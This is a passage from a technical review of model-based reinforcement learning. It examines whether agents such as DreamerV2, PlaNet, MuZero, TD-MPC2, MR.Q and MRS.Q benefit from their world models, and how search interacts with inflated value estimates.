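The evidence on DreamerV2 suggests that an agent can fail LoCA even though it uses its model. When DreamerV2's model overestimated the changed target, the agent preferred that target, as an agent that uses its model should. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a similar case, in which DreamerV2 missed a newly opened shortcut, and attributes this to the policy's dependence on a world model that continued to predict harm from lava.

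PlaNet's failure is easier to diagnose than MuZero's because PlaNet has no policy or value network that could be out of date. It chooses every action by searching its model, and the model's reward predictions were wrong. In MuZero, a correct reward model might still not change the route if the value network was out of date or the policy prior kept the search away from the alternative. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to check the predicted rewards, values and policy after phase 2, then replace each with a correct version to see which replacement changes the route.

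### What a success would have to rule out

The local-forgetting experiments are good causal evidence that DreamerV2 uses its model to train its policy. When Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed which experience trained the model, the policy changed in places the agent hadn't recently visited. DreamerV2's actor and critic learn from imagined rollouts, so the new reward had to reach them through the model. The result isn't evidence about planning at test time, because DreamerV2 doesn't roll its model forward when it acts. PlaNet does, and the result shows that its search can find the new route once the model is accurate.

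Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues go further and say that this kind of adaptation requires an internal world model. That is true only if a replay buffer counts as a model, as van Hasselt and colleagues proposed. A Q-learning agent with no learned model would also adapt if it had a local-forgetting buffer that covered the whole maze. Replaying the new reward would lower the value of the square next to the west exit. Replaying older moves would then lower the value of the next square, and so on, until the agent turned east in the middle. Agents such as MuZero and DreamerV3 also learn values from replay, so researchers would need to test a model-free agent with the same buffer and the same amount of training before crediting the learned model with their success.

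Generalisation could also produce a false success, because a network might lower its values for everything that looks like the route west without computing where that route leads. Cutting the west reward from 4 to 3 instead of to 1 would be one way to check. West would still be the better choice from the middle, so an agent that calculates the consequences should keep its route, while one that has only learned to avoid the place where rewards fell might turn east.

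## TD-MPC2 and MR.Q: similar models with and without search

The LoCA experiments change the task to test whether an agent uses its model. Another approach is to compare two agents that learn nearly the same model when only one of them searches it, as with TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. Both control simulated robots and train a model to predict rewards and the next latent state. TD-MPC2 searches its model before every action, while MR.Q trains its model only to improve its features and never rolls it forward to act. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2.

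### Two agents with nearly the same model

In continuous control, an action is a list of numbers, such as the torque at each of a robot's joints, so a search has to sample actions instead of trying them all. TD-MPC2 samples them using model-predictive control (MPC), looking three steps ahead. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) tested the agent on 104 tasks with a single set of training settings and reported significantly better results than earlier agents.

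Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the real benefit of training a model lies in the features it produces. They built MR.Q to find out how well an agent could do with those features alone. For a single step, and leaving out the weights on each term, the two agents' losses are

$$L_{\text{TD-MPC2}} = \ell\big(F(z,a),\, z'\big) + \ell\big(R(z,a),\, r\big) + \ell\big(Q(z,a),\; r + \gamma\, Q(z', \pi(z'))\big)$$

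$$L_{\text{MR.Q}} = \ell\big(F(z,a),\, z'\big) + \ell\big(R(z,a),\, r\big) + \ell\big(D(z,a),\, d\big)$$

z is the latent state for the current observation, and z′ is the latent state for the next one. F predicts z′, R predicts the reward r, and D predicts d, which marks whether the episode has ended. Q estimates the value of taking action a and then following the policy network π. Both agents sum the loss over a short unroll of three steps in TD-MPC2 and five in MR.Q. Neither agent reconstructs the observation.

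In TD-MPC2, the value loss and the model's losses train the encoder together. In MR.Q, only the model's losses train the encoder, and the value function and policy network use its features without updating it. MR.Q's value targets are model-free. Each target adds three steps of real rewards to the lower of two value estimates, and taking the lower one guards against overestimation.

MR.Q therefore uses its model for only one of the four jobs, shaping the features. TD-MPC2 also uses its model to choose actions, in training and at test time. Neither agent uses imagined rollouts to compute value targets.

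### The three-step search

TD-MPC2 scores a candidate sequence by adding the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the state where the sequence stops:

$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{2} \gamma^t R(z_t, a_t) + \gamma^3\, Q\big(z_3, \pi(z_3)\big)$$

With the standard settings, which Chang and colleagues also used, each round of the search scores 512 action sequences. The policy network proposes 24 of them, and the rest are random variations of the current plan. The search keeps the 64 best sequences, moves the centre of its random samples towards them, and repeats this for six rounds. It then picks one of the best sequences, favouring higher scores, and executes its first action.

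If rewards arrive at a steady rate and the discount factor is 0.99, the first three steps account for only about 3 per cent of the discounted total. The rest of the score comes from the value function, Q. As with Dreamer's rollouts, the value function matters at least as much as the model.

### How a model can make values easier to learn

MR.Q's design starts from a simple case. Suppose the agent describes each state and action by a list of features x, and both the reward and the expected next features are linear in x:

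$$E[r] = x^{\top} w_r, \qquad E[x'] = x^{\top} W$$

The expected reward one step later is then xᵀWw_r, and t steps later it is xᵀWᵗw_r. Adding these up with discounting gives the value:

$$Q(s,a) = x^{\top} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, W^t w_r$$

If features can predict rewards and their own future, the value is a weighted sum of those features. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a model-free learner using the same linear features would reach the same weights. They also proved that the error in the value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a combination of the worst errors in the reward and feature predictions. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, that multiplier is 100. The worst errors are taken over every state and action, including those missing from the data.

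MR.Q relaxes this theory. In the equations above, the next features depend on the policy's next action, so they would change whenever the policy changed. MR.Q instead predicts the encoding of the next state and uses a nonlinear value network. When Fujimoto and colleagues made the value function linear again, the Gym score fell by 1.17, which was most of the agent's score. The features may be closer to linear than ordinary ones, but not linear enough for MR.Q to do without the nonlinear network.

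### MR.Q's results without search

Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 environments with the same settings throughout. Five were locomotion tasks from Gym, a standard collection of environments, and 57 were Atari games. The other 56 were 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, each run once with joint measurements and once with camera images.

MR.Q had the highest average score in both versions of the Control Suite, ahead of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. On Gym it came slightly behind TD7, a model-free agent that also learns features by predicting future states. DreamerV3 scored higher than MR.Q on Atari, using 40 times as many parameters, but it did worse than the simpler model-free agent TD3 on Gym and failed to learn the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks.

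To measure what the model's losses contributed, Fujimoto and colleagues removed them and trained the encoder through the value function instead. The Gym score fell by 0.56, on a scale where TD3 scores 1. MR.Q normally scores about 1.46 there, so it would have ended up slightly below TD3. The other scores fell by 0.19 in the Control Suite with joint measurements, by 0.07 with images, and by 0.78 on Atari, where 1 is the human level. (The Control Suite figures are on a scale where the maximum is 1.)

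This supports the auxiliary-signal view, as SPR's results on Atari do, because the model helped a good deal just by shaping the features. Unrolling the model helped less consistently. Training it one step ahead instead of five lowered the Atari score by 0.33, in line with the results for SPR and Muesli, but slightly raised the Gym score.

Fujimoto and colleagues go further and suggest that the representation could be the most valuable part of model-based learning "even in methods that do use planning". MR.Q's scores can't establish that, because they don't measure what TD-MPC2 would lose without its search. Fujimoto and colleagues also concede that search may help reliably only on tasks more complex than those in these benchmarks.

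### A search that fails with a perfect model

Chang and colleagues use a theoretical example to show that a search can fail even when its model and value function are perfect. The example is a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. In each state, one of A actions moves the agent forward, and the others send it to a state it can't leave. The search samples m random sequences of n actions, follows each in the true model, and adds the true value of the final state to the rewards along the way.

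A sequence has a value above zero only if every action in it is the right one, which has a probability of 1/Aⁿ. The chance that at least one sampled sequence succeeds is therefore

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, a three-step search has a 0.63 chance of finding a good sequence. The chance drops to about 0.10 at four steps, 0.01 at five, and one in 10 million at ten. Yet looking one step ahead would solve the problem, because only one of the ten actions leads to a state with any value.

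These numbers don't apply directly to TD-MPC2, because its search isn't uniformly random. A good policy network would propose the right sequence immediately. But if the policy network is poor, repeated rounds of sampling wouldn't help in the chain, because all the failed sequences score zero and the search can't use those scores to improve its next samples. Long searches need guidance from a policy or value function however good the model is, which is one reason to keep the horizon at three steps.

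### Swapping search between the agents

Chang and colleagues then gave MR.Q the same MPC procedure as TD-MPC2 and compared both agents with and without it on 12 Control Suite tasks and the five Gym tasks. They also measured two errors. The dynamics error is the squared difference between predicted and actual latent states over three steps. The value error is the difference between the score the search would give a sequence and the discounted reward the agent earned. They changed MR.Q's encoder so that its latent states had the same scale as TD-MPC2's, which made the dynamics errors comparable.

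The table shows some of the results. Control Suite scores run from 0 to 1,000, while scores in these Gym tasks can reach several thousand or more.

| Task | MR.Q dynamics error (×10⁻⁵) | MR.Q value error | Effect of search on MR.Q | TD-MPC2 dynamics error (×10⁻⁵) | TD-MPC2 value error | Effect of search on TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-stand | 5.3 | 4.0 | −757 | 3.4 | 41.2 | +234 |
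| Walker-run | 3.0 | 12.5 | −263 | 4.4 | 12.2 | +158 |
| Dog-walk | 7.4 | 11.1 | −261 | 10.0 | 2.7 | +3 |
| Dog-stand | 8.6 | 15.5 | −238 | 4.4 | 3.7 | −349 |
| Ant (Gym) | 4.8 | 136.9 | +166 | 11.5 | 538.9 | −1,901 |
| HalfCheetah (Gym) | 5.4 | 208.0 | −8,395 | 15.9 | 59.7 | +6,502 |
| Walker2d (Gym) | 2.5 | 36.6 | −5,870 | 3.3 | 43.6 | −1,963 |

Search lowered MR.Q's score in all 12 Control Suite tasks but raised TD-MPC2's in 11 of them. The size of the agents' prediction errors doesn't explain the difference. MR.Q had the lower dynamics error in 13 of the 17 tasks and the lower value error in 11. In walker-run, the two agents had similar errors, but search raised TD-MPC2's score and lowered MR.Q's. In humanoid-stand, MR.Q's value error was a tenth of TD-MPC2's, yet MR.Q's performance collapsed with search.

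The exceptions are mostly in Gym. Search helped MR.Q in Ant, although the gain is small compared with the variation between runs. Although TD-MPC2 was built around search, search hurt it in Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d. It helped only in HalfCheetah, the only one of these five tasks where an episode doesn't end if the robot falls over.

Chang and colleagues conclude that model accuracy alone doesn't determine whether search helps. Their measurements support this only for familiar actions, because they tested each model's predictions in 50 situations taken from the trained agent's own behaviour. Search also evaluates hundreds of action sequences that the agent will reject, and a model can be accurate for the chosen actions but badly wrong about the others, as He and colleagues found with MuZero. The experiment doesn't show whether MR.Q's model is worse than TD-MPC2's for the rejected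 sequences.

### How search leads to inflated values

Chang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the policy that gathers the data and the policy whose value the agent learns. Both agents train Q to predict the reward of following the policy network. When search chooses the actions, however, the stored data show the results of actions that may be quite different from the policy network's.

Suppose Q is far too high for one action. The policy network is trained to maximise Q, so it shifts towards that action. An agent that acts with its policy network would soon try the action, get a lower return than Q predicted and correct the estimate. An agent that acts by search may choose a different action and never correct the estimate. The inflated value then enters the training targets for earlier states. It also enters the search, which is likely to select action sequences that end in states with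 inflated values. Hamrick and colleagues saw a similar failure in MuZero when breadth-first search repeatedly selected for errors in the value network.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, had already found this problem in TD-MPC2. They illustrate it with a small graph that has two end states, one of which the agent overvalues. When the agent starts on the left, a one-step search always leads it to the better end state, where it earns a reward of 10, so it never visits the overvalued state and never corrects the error. When it later starts on the right, it goes to the wrong end state because of that error. An agent that went to the state with the highest estimated value, without searching, would have visited the overvalued state and corrected the error at once.

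Lin and colleagues compared the values estimated by trained TD-MPC2 agents with the policy network's average return over 100 episodes. The estimates were too high by 15 per cent in Hopper-Stand, where each action has 4 numbers, and by 231 per cent in Dog-Trot, where each has 36. For a humanoid with hands, whose actions each have 61 numbers, they were too high by 746 per cent in a sliding task and 2,159 per cent in a running task.

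They also derived a bound on how far the searching agent can fall short of the best policy, with separate terms for errors in the model and in the value function. Compared with choosing actions greedily, searching H steps multiplies the agent's reliance on the value function by γ^(H−1). For three steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the reduction is only 2 per cent, so by this bound a short search offers little protection against inflated values.

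Chang and colleagues measured how much each agent overestimated the value of the policy that was acting, which in TD-MPC2 is the search. Adding search (MPC) to MR.Q raised the overestimate in nearly every environment. It was smallest in Ant, the one task where search had helped. TD-MPC2 overestimated values less overall, but its overestimates remained high in the five tasks where its search hurt performance.

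This pattern fits the explanation, but the percentages exaggerate the pattern. If Q estimates a return of 130 and the agent earns 100, the estimate is 30 per cent too high. If the agent falls over and earns 50, the same estimate is 160 per cent too high. A large percentage error can therefore be a result of poor performance as well as a cause. Better evidence comes from changing how the agents learn or use their values.

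### Keeping the policy close to the search

One way to reduce the mismatch is to train the policy network to act more like the search. Lin and colleagues did this by adding a term to TD-MPC2's policy loss:

$$L_\pi = -E_{a \sim \pi}\big[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta \log \mu(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

The first two terms favour high-value actions and some variety. In the new term, μ is the distribution of actions that the search produced when the agent collected the data, so the term penalises the policy network for actions that the search was unlikely to take. Similarly, MuZero's policy network learns to imitate the search, which may be one reason why MuZero needs no separate remedy, though its developers haven't tested this.

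The overestimate fell substantially in all four tasks where Lin and colleagues had measured it. After two million steps, the new agent's average score on 14 tasks using a humanoid with hands was more than twice TD-MPC2's. On seven difficult Control Suite tasks, the average gain was slight and came mainly from the dog tasks.

In two tasks, Lin and colleagues also trained the policy network only to imitate stored actions, not to maximise Q, and this version did almost as well. Its policy network could only copy what the agent had done before, so the search must have produced most of the improvement in behaviour. This is good evidence that, at least in these two tasks, search in a learned model helps an agent find better actions during training.

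*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) keeps Lin's policy term and leaves the world model and the search procedure unchanged, but changes the value targets, the value that the search adds at the end of each sequence, and the policy's objective.

### Taking the lowest of ten value estimates

Chang and colleagues objected to training the policy to imitate the search because the search's choices change so quickly. Throughout training, the actions that MPC selected in a given state shifted much more than those of the policy network, which makes them an unstable target. They left the policy loss alone and made the value estimates more cautious. Their agent, MRS.Q, is MR.Q with MPC and ten value functions instead of two:

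$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,10} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

The agent takes the same minimum when the search scores the end of a sequence. The ten networks start from different random weights, so their estimates should be close together for familiar actions and far apart for unfamiliar ones. For example, if the estimates range from 98 to 102 for a familiar action and from 60 to 150 for an unfamiliar one, the minimums are 98 and 60, and the search will probably avoid the unfamiliar action. Like MuZero's policy prior, the minimum keeps the search near familiar actions.

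Chang and colleagues trained each agent ten times on each task, for a million steps each time. The table gives average scores. Gym scores are relative to TD3, and the others are divided by 1,000.

| Agent | Searches to act | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with MPC | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
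| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-MPC2 with Lin's policy term | Yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Plain MPC cut MR.Q's Gym score by more than half, but the cautious value estimates raised it above its original level. Lin's term doubled TD-MPC2's score on the tasks with hands, as in the original study, but slightly lowered it in the Control Suite and on the tasks without hands. Imitating the search isn't always worse. BMPC, another version of TD-MPC2 that trains its policy on the search's actions, had the best Control Suite score (0.86) of all the agents Chang and colleagues tested.

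The ablations give fairly good causal evidence that inflated values were hurting the search. With two value functions instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands. Using twenty made little difference. Chang and colleagues also tested a version that kept the minimum in the training targets but let the search use the average of the ten estimates. Its Gym score fell by 0.33 according to their summary, and by about 0.72 according to their results for individual tasks. Either way, the search did much worse when a few high estimates could lead it to select a sequence.

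Cautious value estimates seem to matter less for an agent that doesn't search. When Fujimoto and colleagues replaced the minimum in MR.Q's targets with an average, the Gym score fell by only 0.09 and the Control Suite scores hardly changed. Their test used two value functions, not ten, but the contrast fits the idea that search makes overestimation worse.

The remedy worked less well for TD-MPC2. Taking the minimum over ten value functions raised its Gym score only from 0.41 to 0.48, a gain within the variation between runs. Ant improved from 1,938 to 4,412, while Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d stayed far below what MR.Q achieves without search. Search had hurt TD-MPC2 in all of these tasks, so overestimation probably isn't its only problem there.

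### Where search still adds little

Even in MRS.Q, search doesn't help everywhere. On the Control Suite, MRS.Q scored slightly lower than MR.Q (0.81 compared with 0.84), and the confidence intervals don't overlap. It did better in some hard tasks, such as humanoid-walk (833 compared with 662), but worse in several simpler ones, including one in which a finger has to turn an object to a target (757 compared with 950). Chang and colleagues suggest that inflated value estimates do less damage in the Control Suite because rewards are frequent and episodes don't end early. The Gym averages, 1.54 and 1.46, are too close to show a clear difference.

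The clear gains are on HumanoidBench. When the robot had hands, MRS.Q scored 783 in running and 812 in walking, compared with 44 and 165 for MR.Q. Even plain MPC raised MR.Q's running score to 272 and its average over these tasks from 0.31 to 0.38. Search therefore harms MR.Q on Gym and the Control Suite, but not on the tasks with the most complex actions.

MRS.Q differs from MR.Q in more than its search and extra value functions, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of search alone. MRS.Q acts without added random noise, normalises its latent states as TD-MPC2 does, and puts more weight on the losses for latent states and for the end of an episode. On HumanoidBench it also picks a new action at every step, whereas MR.Q holds each action for two steps. Chang and colleagues chose the two-step setting because MR.Q did slightly better with it.

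Some of these changes can't explain the gains on HumanoidBench. Putting the noise back lowered the scores by only 0.02, and removing the normalisation raised them. The extra value functions are harder to rule out, since they might have helped MR.Q even without search. Chang and colleagues' ablations don't include a version of MRS.Q that keeps all its other changes but acts with its policy network instead of searching. Search probably produced much of the improvement, since plain MPC also helped in the tasks with hands, but nobody has measured how much.

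The search also takes a lot of computing time. A million steps of HalfCheetah took 10 hours for MR.Q, 16 hours for MR.Q with ten value functions, and 53 hours for MRS.Q. The average score on that task rose from 12,939 for MR.Q to 14,649 for MRS.Q.

### A perfect model for computing targets

TD-MPC2 and MRS.Q use their models to choose actions. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what an accurate model adds when an agent uses it only in training. The agent imagines H steps under its current policy and adds the value estimate at the end, which should give a better estimate than the value network alone:

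$$Q^H(s,a) = r_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V(s_H)$$

The full formula also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. The researchers used this estimate either to train the value function or to update the policy. They tested each version with a learned model and with the environment's own error-free simulator, on five control tasks with nine runs each. Rollouts ranged from 0 to 30 steps.

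At the same rollout length, agents with the learned model learned almost as fast as agents with the simulator. Most agents reached their best performance with rollouts of about five steps, and longer rollouts sometimes made performance worse even with the simulator, particularly when the agent used them to update its policy. Retrace, a model-free method that gets multi-step estimates from stored experience, did nearly as well and needed almost no extra computation. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) extended the study and also concluded that model accuracy isn't what limits these methods.

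The finding applies to models that were already fairly accurate, and Palenicek and colleagues don't claim that a bad model would do no harm. Their rollouts also follow the agent's current policy, where a learned model is likely to be most accurate. A search that compares unusual actions could gain more from a perfect model. Still, when Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero's search the true simulator, they also found only small gains in most tasks.

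### One agent for many tasks

Planning might be more useful when a single agent learns many tasks, because the tasks can share one model of how bodies and objects move. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by comparing MR.Q with Newt, an agent that trains a large world model on many tasks and plans with it. The tasks came from ten groups, including locomotion, manipulation and simple games, and the main experiments trained each agent for 10 million steps.

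MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups. When each agent trained on 200 tasks at once, MR.Q learned faster, averaging 0.11 after two million steps to Newt's 0.08, but both ended up at about the same level. On 28 new tasks, the trained MR.Q agent scored 0.13 before any practice and 0.62 after 200,000 steps on each task, while Newt scored 0.09 and 0.55. Newt's world model evidently didn't give it an advantage in learning new tasks.

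Obando-Ceron and colleagues attribute MR.Q's success to its features, and some of their results support this. MR.Q did better than TD3, which has no encoder and learns directly from joint measurements and an encoding of the task instructions, in three of four groups of tasks and about equally well in the fourth. MR.Q's features were also more varied. In two of the groups, 95 per cent of their variation took 89 and 66 dimensions to capture, compared with 21 and 15 for TD3. In a separate experiment with single tasks, adding the model's losses to PPO, a model-free agent, improved it at every network size.

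But TD3 alone, without the features that MR.Q's model produces, also matched or beat Newt in all four groups, so those features can't be the only reason for MR.Q's lead over Newt. MR.Q and Newt differ in more than planning, including in how they learn values, so comparing them doesn't isolate planning as Chang and colleagues' experiment does. Obando-Ceron and colleagues note that their results may not extend to tasks that require long sequences of decisions, and they suggest combining MR.Q's features with planning, citing MRS.Q as an example.
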